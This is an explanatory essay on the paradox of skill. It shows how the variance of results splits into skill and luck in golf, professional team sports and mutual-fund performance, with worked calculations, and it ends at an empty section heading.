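# The paradox of skill and how noise narrows the differences between competitors

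## Skill, luck and noise in a contest

The paradox of skill is the claim that when both ability and chance affect a contest, chance decides a larger part of the results as competitors get better, because they also tend to become more alike in ability. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould developed the idea from baseball statistics to explain why no major-league player since Ted Williams in 1941 has batted .400 (four hits in every ten times at bat). The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin named the idea in his essay *The Paradox of Skill* (2012) and extended it to business and investing.

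In golf, the lower score wins. Suppose a professional who averages 70 strokes a round plays an amateur who averages 90, and that the wind, the bounces and each player's putting that day typically move a score up or down by about three strokes. Even if luck takes nine strokes off the amateur's score and adds nine to the professional's, she still wins, 79 to 81. Now suppose she plays another professional, who averages 71. Luck affects the scores as much as before, but a single lucky putt can now cancel the difference in ability, and the slightly weaker player wins roughly two rounds in five.

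Mind Matters' *The Paradox of Luck and Skill* (2019) compares two golf foursomes. Among four work friends, one of them much better than the rest, ability mostly determines who wins; among four of the world's top golfers, luck does. The difference depends mainly on how close the players are in ability rather than how well they play, since luck would also decide among four friends who all played equally badly. Top professionals are closely matched because the route to the top has removed nearly everybody who is much worse than they are.

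### Terms

Skill is the part of a competitor's results that comes from their own ability and would recur if they played the contest again. Luck is the part that neither competitor controls and that would not recur. Noise is the random variation that produces luck by moving a result away from what skill alone would give. For example, a gust of wind on the sixteenth hole is noise, and the two strokes it adds to a golfer's score are that player's bad luck.

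Definitions of luck differ. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Mauboussin gave three conditions for luck: it happens to a person or an organisation, it can be good or bad, and it is reasonable to think that something else could have happened. His shortcut is to ask what a person controls, so people who "make their own luck" by working harder are showing skill. *Ludometrics* (2018), a paper on measuring luck in games, instead counts whatever is regular in a player's results as skill and the fluctuations as luck, including those caused by the player's own erratic play. The two tests mostly agree, but they differ on cases like a chess master who leaves a piece undefended once in ten years. The mistake is a matter of skill under Mauboussin's test, because she could have avoided it, and luck under the *Ludometrics* test, because it will not recur. The arithmetic below uses the *Ludometrics*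 test, because a record of repeated results shows what recurs but not what anyone controlled.

### Absolute and relative skill

A golfer's average of 70 strokes measures absolute skill, but whether the golfer wins depends on who else is playing. The skill gap is the difference in skill between two competitors. It was 20 strokes in the first match above and one stroke in the second. The skill spread is how widely skill varies across the whole field.

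Mauboussin illustrates the difference between absolute and relative performance with a case from Phil Rosenzweig of IMD Business School. A large American retailer set out to sell its stock faster and raised its inventory turnover from 3.4 times a year in 1994 to 4.6 in 2002. Over the same period, its main competitor went from 5.1 to 8.1. The first retailer had improved by about a third, but the gap between them had doubled, from 1.7 turns to 3.5. Batting averages can hide improvement in a similar way. A hitter's average depends on the pitchers he faces as well as his own skill, so if hitters and pitchers improve at the same rate, it stays roughly the same.

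Data Golf's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a working model that forecasts professional golf from relative skill. The model expresses a golfer's skill as strokes gained against a common baseline (originally the average PGA Tour professional). It first adjusts scores for the strength of the field, since beating a PGA Tour field by two strokes is a better performance than beating a European Tour field by two. It then uses these relative numbers to calculate the chance that one golfer beats another. The model doesn't need an absolute scale, because making every player in a field five strokes better wouldn't change the finishing order.

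### Result = skill + luck

To say how much luck matters, we need a measure of variation. The scores 93, 99, 101 and 107, for example, have an average of 100, so they lie −7, −1, +1 and +7 points from it. The variance is the average of the squared distances, (49 + 1 + 1 + 49) / 4 = 25. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 5 points, and gives a rough idea of how far a typical score lies from the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of them fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 percent within two. The skill spread of a field is the standard deviation of its members' skill.

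The basic model of a contest adds two numbers:

result = skill + luck

Mauboussin pictures two jars of numbered cards, one for skill and one for luck. Each competitor draws a card from each jar and adds the two numbers. Luck averages zero across the field, and a great season like Williams's .406 in 1941 requires a card far above average from each jar.

The four scores above come from about the smallest possible version of this model. The skill jar holds two cards, +4 and −4, and the luck jar holds two, +3 and −3. Each score is 100 plus one card from each jar, so the four possible scores are 107, 101, 99 and 93. The variance of the skill jar is 16 and the variance of the luck jar is 9, which add up to 25, the variance of the scores. Variances add like this whenever skill and luck are independent, meaning that knowing a competitor's skill doesn't help predict which luck card comes up. The standard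 deviations, 4 and 3, combine to 5 rather than 7 because good luck often goes to a weak player and partly cancels the weakness.

From the rule comes the skill share:

skill share = variance of skill ÷ variance of results

The ratio runs from 0, where results are all luck, to 1, where they are all skill. In the toy field it is 16 ÷ 25 = 0.64, which leaves 0.36 for luck.

Suppose the players are more alike, so that the skill cards are +1 and −1, while the luck jar stays the same. The results are now 104, 102, 98 and 96, with a variance of 10, and the skill share is 1 ÷ 10 = 0.10. Luck now accounts for nine-tenths of the variance, up from about a third. If every player also improved by 20 points, the results would be 124, 122, 118 and 116, and the skill share would still be 0.10.

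Improvement alone doesn't change the skill share. The share falls only if the spread of skill narrows proportionally more than the spread of luck. If the luck cards had narrowed in the same proportion, to +0.75 and −0.75, the share would have stayed at 0.64. Gould and Mauboussin both argue that the spread of skill in real fields does narrow as competitors improve, through wider recruitment and better training, but the arithmetic can't establish this.

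Readers can easily mistake a skill share for a winning percentage. In the first toy field the stronger player always wins, because she scores 101 with bad luck and the weaker player scores 99 with good luck, but the skill share is only 0.64. In the second field luck makes up 90 percent of the variance, but the stronger player still wins three times in four, losing only when she draws the bad card and her opponent draws the good one. Turning a skill gap into a winning chance takes a separate calculation.

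The model also fails in real contests where circumstances favour the strong. Adam Grant, who interviewed Mauboussin for Wharton, raised the case of a baseball player who bats right after another very good hitter. His numbers go up, but not because of ability or chance. Skill and circumstance are then no longer independent, so their variances no longer add. If the +4 player in the toy field always drew the +3 card, the only results would be 107 and 93, with a variance of 49 instead of 25. Because the advantage recurs, anyone who compares one season with the next will credit it to skill. The sign of this error is a drop in the player's numbers when he changes teams.

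The model also fails when a single number can't capture skill. Playing styles can beat one another in a circle, as the moves in rock-paper-scissors do. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (2020) deals with this by splitting the variance of a game's outcomes into skill (what the players' ratings explain), chance, and non-transitivity, the name for such circles. The paper tests the split on an artificial game in which the designer can set how often a coin flip decides the outcome and how large a bonus the winner at rock-paper-scissors gets. More coin flips push the chance component towards 1, and a bigger bonus shrinks the skill component. In real data, the sign of non-transitivity is a player who keeps beating one particular opponent whom the ratings favour.

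### Which field, and how many trials

How much of golf is luck depends on which players are being compared, because the skill share is calculated from the variance of skill among them. *Ludometrics* defines returns to skill as how much the players in a given population differ in the results they would get against opponents drawn at random from that population, and luck as the complement. *Variance decompositions* likewise draws its two players from a stated set. *The relative roles of skill and luck within 11 different golfer populations* takes up the question separately for each population. Even for the same players, the answer varies with what counts as the contest. Rendleman, in *Shotmaking on the PGA TOUR*, scored each type of shot as its own contest and found that winning at putting, approach shots or short shots takes much more luck than winning at driving.

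The number of trials matters as much as the field. Over repeated contests a player's skill stays and the luck partly cancels, so the variance of luck in an average of *n* results is the single-contest variance divided by *n*. The skill share of the average is therefore

variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of luck ÷ *n*)

For the two toy fields, with the same luck in both, this gives:

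| Contests averaged | Skill share, skill spread 4 | Skill share, skill spread 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

One person could call this game nine-tenths luck and another could call it 2 percent luck, and both would be right.

A casino is the extreme case of repetition making a small edge reliable. *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2020) borrows an example from the investment researchers Richard Grinold and Ronald Kahn, in which a roulette wheel with 37 slots gives the house an edge of 2.7 percent on a one-dollar bet on red. Over a single bet, the edge is 0.027 times the size of the random variation, too small to notice. Over a million bets, the total edge grows a million-fold but the random variation only a thousand-fold (the square root of a million), so the edge is 27 times the variation and the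 house is all but certain to come out ahead. To a lesser degree, the same is true of a five-set tennis match, which has enough points that the better player usually wins. But two excellent players of identical skill, another of Mauboussin and Callahan's examples, will produce results that look random however many matches they play, because there is no gap in skill for repetition to reveal.

The formula assumes that skill stays constant across trials. Data Golf gives recent rounds more weight than old ones when it estimates a golfer's skill, which makes sense only if skill drifts. When skill drifts, the formula overstates skill's share of the results in long records. Splitting a record in two reveals this, because the halves agree less well than the predicted share implies.

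The winner of a large tournament tends to be much luckier than the rest of the field, so the winner's luck doesn't measure luck's overall share in golf. Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman, in the work behind their *What It Takes to Win on the PGA TOUR* (2012), found that winning a typical four-round event takes about ten strokes of favourable random variation. Slate's *Does winning a golf tournament come down to skill or luck?* (2010) compared this with the three strokes per tournament that Tiger Woods gained by better putting, and concluded that luck was potentially three times more important. But the ten strokes describe only winners. If luck has a standard deviation of three strokes per round, its standard deviation over four rounds is six, and about one player in twenty will gain ten or more strokes from luck in a given week. Chance's *Luck and Skill in Tournament Golf* (2018) counts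 156 players in the first round of the 2005 U.S. Open. If all of them played four rounds, about seven would be that lucky and the winner would often be one of them, while the average player would have no net luck.

### An outsider in the field

An AI system's skill can be far outside the range of the people it competes with. Suppose 99 professionals from the narrow field, with a skill spread of 1 and luck with a standard deviation of 3, are joined by an AI system that is ten points better than their average. The AI system wins about 99 matches in every 100, because its ten-point skill gap is more than twice the standard deviation of the luck in a match (about 4.2 points, counting both sides' luck). Its arrival roughly doubles the variance of skill across all 100 competitors, from 1 to 2, but the skill share of a single result rises only from 0.10 to 0.18, which still suggests a game of mostly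 luck. The skill gap is therefore the better guide to how one exceptional competitor will do, and the skill share of the field can be badly misleading.

The 99 wins depend on two assumptions. The first is that the task leaves room for a ten-point gap. In some tasks, limits on what anyone can know or control may cap performance well short of that. The second is that a large gap can outweigh the noise. If a coin toss settles one match in five no matter who is playing, the AI system loses about one match in ten, however good it becomes. The question about AI is whether a large enough capability gap overcomes the noise in real contests such as games of chance, forecasting, persuasion and open-ended conflict.

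## Separating luck from skill in sports

To calculate a skill share we need the variance of skill, but a league table shows only results. In sports where every game ends in a win or a loss, we can calculate the variance that luck alone would produce by treating each game as a coin flip between equal teams. Subtracting that from the variance in the table gives an estimate of the variance of skill.

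### The subtraction

Score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A fair coin flip averages 0.5 and every result lies 0.5 away from that average, so the variance of one game is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging over *g* games divides the variance by *g*. The procedure is then:

1. Write each team's win percentage as a fraction of its games, so that 41 wins in 82 games is .500.
2. Average the squared distances of the teams from .500, which is the variance of results.
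3. Divide 0.25 by the number of games, which is the variance of luck.
4. Subtract the second variance from the first, which leaves the variance of skill.
5. Divide the variance of skill by the variance of results, which gives the skill share.

In the 2025–26 National Basketball Association (NBA) season, 30 teams played 82 games each. Oklahoma City won the most games (64) and Washington the fewest (17). An average team wins 41, so Oklahoma City adds 23² = 529 to the sum of squared differences from that average, and Washington adds 24² = 576. The sum for all 30 teams is 5,558, or 185.3 per team. Dividing by 82² converts wins to fractions of games won and gives a variance of 0.0276. Luck accounts for 0.25 / 82 = 0.0030 of that variance, and skill accounts for the remaining 0.0245, or 0.89 of the total.

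The same steps for Major League Baseball (MLB) in 2025 and the National Football League (NFL) in 2024 give:

| Season | Games per team | Variance of results | Variance of luck | Variance of skill | Skill share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA 2025–26 | 82 | 0.0276 | 0.0030 | 0.0245 | 0.89 |
| MLB 2025 | 162 | 0.0050 | 0.0015 | 0.0035 | 0.69 |
| NFL 2024 | 17 | 0.0461 | 0.0147 | 0.0314 | 0.68 |

If luck alone decided every game, the standard deviation of teams' win percentages would be about 0.121 over 17 games, 0.055 over 82 and 0.039 over 162. In baseball's 162-game season that is 6.4 wins, so in a league of 30 identical teams, a total of one or two would usually finish with at least 94 wins or at most 68. Palmer (2017), in *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball*, simulated a thousand seasons in which a coin flip decided every game. The standard deviation of wins was 6.35,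 against 6.36 in theory.

Palmer also pooled several seasons for each sport, from about 2010 to 2016. His figures imply skill shares of 0.87 in basketball, 0.66 in baseball and 0.58 in football. The basketball and baseball shares are close to the single-season figures above. The football share is lower than its single-season figure, which comes from a small sample.

### The length of record at which luck and skill count equally

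Baseball and football have nearly the same skill share in the table, but a baseball team plays more than nine times as many games. To compare the sports themselves, find the number of games at which the variance of luck equals the variance of skill:

*K* = 0.25 ÷ variance of skill

*K*, the number of games after which skill accounts for half the variance in the standings, is about 10 in the NBA, 8 in the NFL and 71 in MLB. Baseball teams reach that point in mid-June. A football game is about as informative about skill as a basketball game, but skill accounts for less of the variance in the final NFL standings because the season is so short.

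Economists often measure how evenly matched a league is with the Noll-Scully ratio, the standard deviation of wins divided by the standard deviation expected if coin flips decided every game. It is 3.0 for the NBA season above and 1.8 for each of the other two. The ratio carries the same information as the skill share, which equals 1 − 1/ratio², and has the same weakness. It rises with the number of games, as Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) point out in *How Often Does the Best Team Win?*, so it makes baseball look less balanced than it is and football more balanced.

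### Shrinking a record toward the average

A team that has won its first five games is probably good, but probably not good enough to win every game. Teams at the top of a league table tend to have had good luck as well as skill, and the luck doesn't carry over. Their later results therefore tend to fall back toward the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A sensible estimate of a team's skill is closer to the average than its record so far.

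The baseball analyst who writes as Tom Tango estimates a team's skill by adding a fixed number of average games, *K*, to its record. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces the baseball writer Phil Birnbaum's explanation of the rule. For MLB seasons up to 2009, the standard deviation of win percentages was 0.070 and that of luck was 0.039, which leaves 0.058 for skill and makes *K* 74 games, or 37 wins and 37 losses. A team that finishes 100–62 becomes 137–99, or .581, which is equivalent to 94 wins in a full season. A team that starts 2–6 becomes 39–43, or .476, which is equivalent to 77 wins.

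It looks odd to add the same 74 games to a record of 8 games and a record of 162, and Birnbaum worked through the algebra because he doubted it. The reason is short. The best estimate keeps a fraction of the team's distance from average equal to the skill share of its record. For a record of *g* games that share is

variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + 0.25 ÷ *g*) = *g* ÷ (*g* + *K*)

and keeping *g* parts in *g* + *K* is exactly what adding *K* average games does. For the 100-win team the fraction is 162 / 236 = 0.69. A reader of the post gave the intuition. There are two guesses at a team's skill, its own record and the league average. The record gets more accurate with every game, while the error of the league average depends only on how much teams differ, which stays the same all season.

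Insurance actuaries use the same formula to weigh a client's own claims against those of similar clients. Gelman recognised it as a Bayesian estimate, which combines prior knowledge of a group with data on one member. In this case, the spread of the group is fixed at a single best guess. The Bayesian version also gives a margin of error. Using the formula in Stanford's course notes, *Regression to the mean*, the standard deviation of the estimate for the 100-win team is about 0.033, or five wins, so the team's true level was probably between 89 and 99 wins.

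The rule doesn't specify which average to shrink toward. The discussion of *Tango's 11 points to think about* (2004) raises this problem for hitters. The average of all major-league players is easy to compute and the right target for a player picked at random. But someone who knows that the player is big, strong and left-handed would rather use the average of such players, and nobody has a reliable figure for it. Choosing the wrong group distorts the estimate most when the player's record is short, because the average then gets most of the weight.

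The American League East, a division of five baseball teams, gives a small test of the rule. The table shows each team's wins in 2025, the estimate after adding 71 average games (the *K* for that season), and its wins in 2026. The Yankees and the Orioles played only 161 games in 2026.

| Team | Wins in 2025 | Shrunken estimate | Wins in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Blue Jays | 94 | 90 | 79 |
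| New York Yankees | 94 | 90 | 93 |
| Boston Red Sox | 89 | 87 | 87 |
| Tampa Bay Rays | 77 | 78 | 98 |
| Baltimore Orioles | 75 | 77 | 79 |

As forecasts, the raw 2025 records missed by 8.6 wins on average and the shrunken ones by 7.3. That is an improvement, but five teams are too few to prove much, and neither forecast was close for the Rays. The rule estimates how good a team was in the season just played, and a forecast must also allow for changes to the team over the winter.

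Palmer thinks luck explains all of the year-to-year fall in good teams' records. He simulated a thousand seasons in which the teams' skill had a standard deviation of nine wins, and the teams that won about 90 games had the skill of an 86.5-win team. Real teams since 1901 that won about 90 games averaged 86.6 wins the next year, and most other win totals matched about as well. But a standard deviation of nine wins describes baseball only since about 1970. By Palmer's own figures, it was around 13 wins in the first half of the twentieth century. When skill varies that much, luck pulls teams back toward the average less than his simulation predicts, so some of the fall in the real records must come from teams getting better or worse.

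### Team strength from betting odds

Lopez and colleagues start from bookmakers' pre-game odds rather than win totals. Odds carry more information than a result, because a win counts the same in the standings whether the team was a narrow favourite or an overwhelming one. The data cover nearly every regular-season game in the NBA, NFL, MLB and National Hockey League (NHL) from 2006 to 2016, except that the NFL data stop a season earlier.

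To convert betting odds into probabilities, first find how often a bet must win to break even. If bettors must stake $127 to win $100 on the Chicago Cubs against Arizona, they break even when the Cubs win 127 / 227 = 55.9 percent of the time. Bettors on Arizona break even at 46.1 percent. The two add up to 102 percent because the bookmaker takes a cut, so dividing each by 1.02 removes the cut and gives 54.8 and 45.2 percent. Lopez and colleagues sorted games into ten groups by these probabilities and compared them with the results. They found no evidence that the odds were inaccurate in any of the four sports.

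Their model then explains the probabilities in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, where 0 means an even game and 1 means a 73 percent chance of winning. The log-odds of a home win equal the home team's strength minus the visitors' strength, plus a home advantage and an error for that game. Each team's strength can drift from week to week and between seasons, with a pull toward the league average. Because the model accounts for each game's opponent and venue, a hard schedule doesn't make a team look weak.

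The standard deviation of team strength was 0.18 in MLB, 0.25 in the NHL, 0.56 in the NFL and 0.66 in the NBA. At a neutral ground, a team one standard deviation above average would beat an average team about 55 percent of the time in baseball and 66 percent in basketball. Lopez and colleagues also estimated how often the better of two randomly drawn teams would win at a neutral ground. The median was 56 percent in MLB, 57 in the NHL, 64 in the NFL and 67 in the NBA. The better team had more than a 75 percent chance of winning in about a quarter of NBA pairings, but in almost none in baseball or hockey. By these measures, football is close to basketball and far from baseball, as it is by the values of *K*.

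Estimates of team strength based only on games already played predicted a team's later win percentage better than its record to date or its points difference did, most clearly early in the season. By the middle of an NBA season, the record predicted about as well. The model's baseball forecasts were a little worse than the bookmakers' odds, probably because it doesn't account for who is pitching.

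This approach measures skill only as bettors see it, so a good team that nobody has noticed yet counts as average. This may be why the baseball spread of 0.18, or roughly seven wins a season, is smaller than the nine wins estimated by subtraction. The method also needs a busy betting market, which few contests outside professional sport have.

### How often the best team finishes top

Even with exact knowledge of each team's strength, no one could be sure which would win the league. In *Randomness in Competitions*, Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues (2012) model this uncertainty with a single parameter, *q*, the probability that the weaker team wins a game. They assume *q* is the same however much weaker that team is. To measure it, they went through each league's results day by day and counted how often the winner stood lower in the table than the loser. This happened in 44 percent of about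 163,000 baseball games.

They then ranked the teams by strength and simulated seasons of realistic length:

| League | Games per team | Upset rate | Best team finishes top |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLB | 162 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| NFL | 16 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| NHL | 80 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| NBA | 80 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The best team often fails to win the title because the second-best team is almost as good. In the model of baseball, with about 25 teams, the best team wins 56 percent of its games and the worst 44 percent, with the others evenly spaced between them. Teams next to each other in the ranking differ by less than one expected win a season, while luck shifts a team's record by about six wins. Roughly the top √*N* teams in a league of *N* have a realistic chance of the title. The total number of games would have to grow with the cube of the number of teams to ensure that the best team wins. Doubling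 the league would therefore require eight times as many games.

Knockout tournaments need far fewer games, only 15 for 16 teams, but they are much less reliable. If the weaker team wins 40 percent of games, the best of 16 teams has a 60 percent chance of winning each of the four games it needs, so it takes the title 13 percent of the time. The worst team takes it 2.6 percent of the time.

A fixed upset rate is a form of coin-flip noise, which a larger skill gap can't overcome. A rate of 0.44 would result if a coin toss settled 88 percent of games and the stronger team won the rest. Lopez and colleagues' results are evidence against a fixed rate in real leagues, because the favourite's chance of winning varies a great deal from one NBA pairing to another. Ben-Naim and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a fixed rate and note that it fits worse where games are more predictable.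 For the American college basketball tournament, the best-fitting upset rate was 0.18, but the observed rate was 0.28.

The measure of upsets is also biased. Early-season standings are mostly luck, so some apparent upsets are wins by the better team. This pushes the measured upset rate toward one half and makes teams look more alike than they are. Spacing baseball teams evenly between .440 and .560 gives a skill spread of about 5.6 wins, compared with nine from subtraction. With a spread of nine wins in a single 30-team league, the best team finishes first 40 percent of the time in Palmer's simulation. The 0.31 for baseball is therefore probably too low, but even at 40 percent the best team usually doesn't finish first.

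Playoffs further reduce the best team's chance of winning the title. When Palmer simulated a format with eight playoff teams, the best team made the playoffs 86 percent of the time but won the title only 22 percent of the time.

### When the subtraction misleads

The subtraction attributes to skill all the variation that coin flips don't explain, including variation caused by differences in schedule. For example, two baseball teams might each win 55 percent of their games against the whole league, but one plays opponents who average .520 and the other plays opponents who average .480. Palmer's rule of thumb, which puts the chance of winning at one half plus the difference between the two teams' percentages, predicts that they win 53 and 57 percent of their games, or 86 and 92 wins. The gap is about as large as one standard deviation of luck, and the subtraction counts it as skill. Schedules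 can also hide skill. The NFL schedules some extra games between teams that finished high in their divisions, which pulls good records toward .500. If the average record of opponents differs much between teams, and especially if strong teams face stronger opponents, the win percentages need adjusting or should be replaced by a model like that of Lopez and colleagues.

Home advantage mostly cancels over a full season because teams play half their games at home, but it matters in short records. Lopez and colleagues estimate that an NBA team beats an equal opponent 62 percent of the time at home, so an average team that plays seven of its first ten games at home should expect about 5.5 wins instead of 5. A correlation between early-season standings and the number of home games played is a sign of this effect. The advantage can also change over time. Home teams won 59.5 percent of NBA games in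 the 2006–2016 data but about 56 percent in 2025–26, so a correction based on older data can be too large.

Some home advantages are specific to one team. Denver's is worth about 1.7 more wins a season than a typical NBA team's, and Lopez and colleagues suspect that altitude is the reason. Because the advantage recurs every year, subtracting the variance expected from luck leaves it counted as skill. Comparing Denver's home and away records reveals the advantage.

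The formula for luck also assumes that every game is a coin flip, which is slightly wrong whenever one side is the favourite. A team with a 60 percent chance of winning each game has 96 percent of the luck variance of an evenly matched team. Correcting for unequal teams in the NBA season above raises the skill share only from 0.89 to 0.90.

A team's strength can change during the season, such as through injuries or trades. The season total averages over the change, so the shrunken estimate no longer matches the team's current strength. The Chicago Bulls started the 2025–26 season 5–0. Adding ten average games gives an estimate of .664, but they won only 26 of their remaining 77 games, or .338. Luck and the uncertainty of a five-game estimate would produce a miss that large only about one time in fifty.

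Comparing halves of a season across a whole league can show whether teams' strength has drifted. The Hardball Times' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* notes that two halves of a record should correlate at 0.5 when each contains *K* games. For halves of *g* games, the expected correlation is *g* ÷ (*g* + *K*), which is 0.80 for the NBA season and 0.53 for the MLB one. If the correlation between the first and second halves is much lower than expected, while the correlation between odd-numbered and even-numbered games is about as expected, strength has drifted. With only 30 teams, though, a correlation expected to be 0.53 can easily come out at 0.4 or 0.65 by chance.

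With so few teams, subtracting the variance of luck from the variance of results gives an imprecise estimate of the variance of skill. In Palmer's coin-flip seasons, the standard deviation of wins typically varied by about 0.9 from one season to the next, although the teams were identical every time. A single extreme team can also have a large effect. The 2025 Colorado Rockies, who won 43 games and lost 119, account for more than a third of the sum of squares for all of baseball, and without them the skill share falls from 0.69 to 0.53. In a very small group, the variance of results can be smaller than the variance of luck, which makes the estimated variance of skill negative. Leaving out one team at a time shows how much an estimate depends on any single team, and pooling ten seasons cuts the random error to about a third.

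League rules can also be designed to narrow the spread of skill. In a draft, the weakest teams usually choose new players first, which helps them catch up. Lopez and colleagues found that between seasons a team's strength moves back toward the average by 31 percent in the NFL, 38 percent in the NBA and MLB, and 46 percent in the NHL. This is in addition to the movement of results toward the average that luck produces. The draft can also backfire, because a bad team can benefit from losing more games to get an earlier pick. Lopez and colleagues suggest this is why the worst NBA teams are further from the average than the best ones.

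In a league whose rules balance the teams, a low share of variation in results due to skill is weak evidence that the players are alike. A draft could spread very unequal players evenly and leave the teams almost identical. Signs of this include a spread that narrows suddenly just after a rule change, or one that narrows between teams but not between players. A test of the paradox of skill therefore has to rule out that league rules made the teams alike.

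## Separating luck from skill in investing

A mutual fund pools the money of many savers. An active fund pays a manager to try to beat the market by choosing investments, while an index fund holds the whole market, or a published list of stocks, at very low cost. Savers who pay for an active fund want a skilled manager. Past returns are most of the evidence they have, but the subtraction method used for sports works badly on those returns.

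In a league of coin flips we know how large luck is before the season starts, but with funds we have to estimate it from each fund's own returns. A fund that holds 500 stocks stays close to the market, while one that holds 20 can beat or trail it by a wide margin through luck alone. A fund that has run for ten years also has only ten yearly results. Using its 120 monthly returns instead gives a better estimate of how much the returns vary, but not of the average return, whose precision depends on how many years the record covers.

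A fund's alpha, its average return above a benchmark, depends on which benchmark is used. If small companies do well, a fund that buys only small companies will beat an index of large ones even if its manager picks the stocks at random. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found what looked like strong evidence of skill among the best funds when they compared them with the overall market. Most of that evidence disappeared when the benchmark also accounted for how heavily each fund invested in small companies and in cheap "value" stocks.

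Market prices also reflect other investors' skill, so someone who buys a stock at random pays a price set by better-informed buyers and sellers and loses little except costs. Investors as a whole earn the market's return. Index investors earn it too, so active investors as a group must also earn it before costs, and one manager can beat the market only if other active investors trail it. Consistent with this, Fama and French found that from 1984 to 2006, the money in active American stock funds earned within 0.2 percentage points a year of the benchmark before fees and trailed it by about one point after them.

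### What luck alone produces

Suppose 1,000 funds have no skill and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. About 31 of them, or 1,000 × (1/2)⁵, would beat it five years in a row. Costs lower that number. If each fund pays 1 percent a year in costs and luck gives its yearly result a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, its chance of beating the market in a given year falls to 42 percent.

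| Years in a row | Winners with no costs | Winners with costs of 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 421 |
| 3 | 125 | 74 |
| 5 | 31 | 13 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 |

These are averages, and the real number can be far from them because funds own many of the same stocks and so share the same luck. One sign of this is a year when far more or far fewer funds than expected beat the market. In 2025, 79 percent of active funds that invest in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 index, compared with 65 percent in 2024. If each fund's luck were independent and costs were 1 percent, the figure would be close to 58 percent every year.

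The second calculation is how long one fund needs before its edge stands out from luck. In notes on Fama and French's work, the economist John Cochrane writes the luck in an average return as the yearly volatility divided by the square root of the number of years. Here volatility means the standard deviation of the fund's yearly return above its benchmark. Researchers usually want an edge of at least two such units, which gives

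years needed = (2 × volatility ÷ edge)²

| Yearly edge | Volatility 3% | Volatility 5% | Volatility 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 years | 100 years | 400 years |
| 2% | 9 years | 25 years | 100 years |
| 4% | 2 years | 6 years | 25 years |

A manager with an edge of 1 percent a year and annual volatility of 5 percent would have only a 50 percent chance of showing a statistically significant edge after a century, because the measured edge is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. A trading contest of a few weeks, such as those between AI models, can therefore reveal skill only if the edge is very large.

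The formula applies to a fund picked before looking at its record. Among 1,000 funds with no skill, about 23 will clear the two-unit bar by luck. To keep the chance that any of them clears it to one in twenty, the bar has to rise to about 3.9 units, which lengthens the record needed from 100 years to 380. A fund's edge, like a team's strength, can also drift, so a change of manager or a sudden change in the fund's volatility is a reason to start counting the years again.

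### Whether winners repeat

The oldest test measures persistence. Researchers rank all the funds in one period, take the best half or quarter, and count how many are still in that group in a later period. The ranking must include funds that later close, because poor funds close more often and leaving them out makes the whole field look better than it was.

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, runs this test every year. Its latest *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, May 2026) counts how many of the funds that ranked in the top half of their category in 2021 stayed there every year after that. If ranks were random, half of the remaining funds would drop out each year.

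| Still in the top half after | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranks | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Large-company funds | 58.7% | 6.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| All American stock funds | 66.4% | 18.3% | 10.4% | 7.9% |

Ganti and colleagues take the 4.5 percent as evidence that success tends to come from luck. That is 15 funds, where random ranks would leave 21, a difference chance could easily produce. But funds that invest in medium-sized and small companies exceeded the random rate, at 8.2 and 9.8 percent, and so did the field as a whole. Over three years the repeat rates were much higher. Of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2023, 29 percent stayed there through 2025, compared with 6.25 percent if ranks were random.

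The large-company funds' results don't resemble coin flips. Only one in eight of those still in the top half in 2022 stayed there in 2023, while seven in eight of those that remained in 2024 stayed in 2025. A likely explanation is that a fund's rank depends heavily on the type of stock it holds. Funds with similar holdings rise and fall together as that type goes in and out of favour, so a few such shifts can change the rankings of hundreds of funds.

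Ganti and colleagues also compared two five-year periods, 2016–2020 and 2021–2025. About 40 percent of the large-company funds in the top half of the first period were in the top half of the second. They conclude that this fell well short of the expected 50 percent, but they count as failures to repeat the quarter of early winners that had closed, merged or changed style by the end. Among the winners still in the category, 53 percent repeated.

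The rankings of the small-company funds reversed. Of those in the best quarter in the first period, 58 percent finished in the worst quarter in the second and under 3 percent in the best. Luck alone would give past winners and past losers the same chances, so this result can't be pure luck either. We would expect this pattern if many funds kept making the same kind of bet and the bet stopped paying.

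Results elsewhere are mixed. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard*, 16 percent of stock funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there for five years in a row, compared with the 6 percent expected by chance. But across two separate five-year periods, S&P Dow Jones Indices found no European category in which more than half the winners repeated. In *Canada Persistence Scorecard*, Nelesen, Hyman and Di Gioia report that three-year repeats in the top quarter were more common than chance would predict in five of seven categories. Persistence was clearer among American funds that buy high-yield bonds, the debt of riskier companies. Of the 38 such funds in the top quarter in 2016–2020, 18 (47 percent) were there again in 2021–2025, though this is a small sample.

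Fama and French object that persistence tests rank funds on short records, so noise largely determines which funds count as winners. They estimate that skill varies across funds with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points a year. If luck has a standard deviation of 5 points, skill's share of the variance in one year's results is 0.06. When skill and luck both follow bell curves, the chance that a top-half fund repeats is 1/2 + arcsin(skill share) ÷ π, or 52 percent. For two five-year periods, the skill share is 0.24 and the chance is 58 percent. The 53 percent repeat rate among surviving large-company funds comes from about 240 funds and has a margin of error of at least six points, so it is consistent both with no skill and with as much skill as Fama and French estimate.

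### Simulating funds without skill

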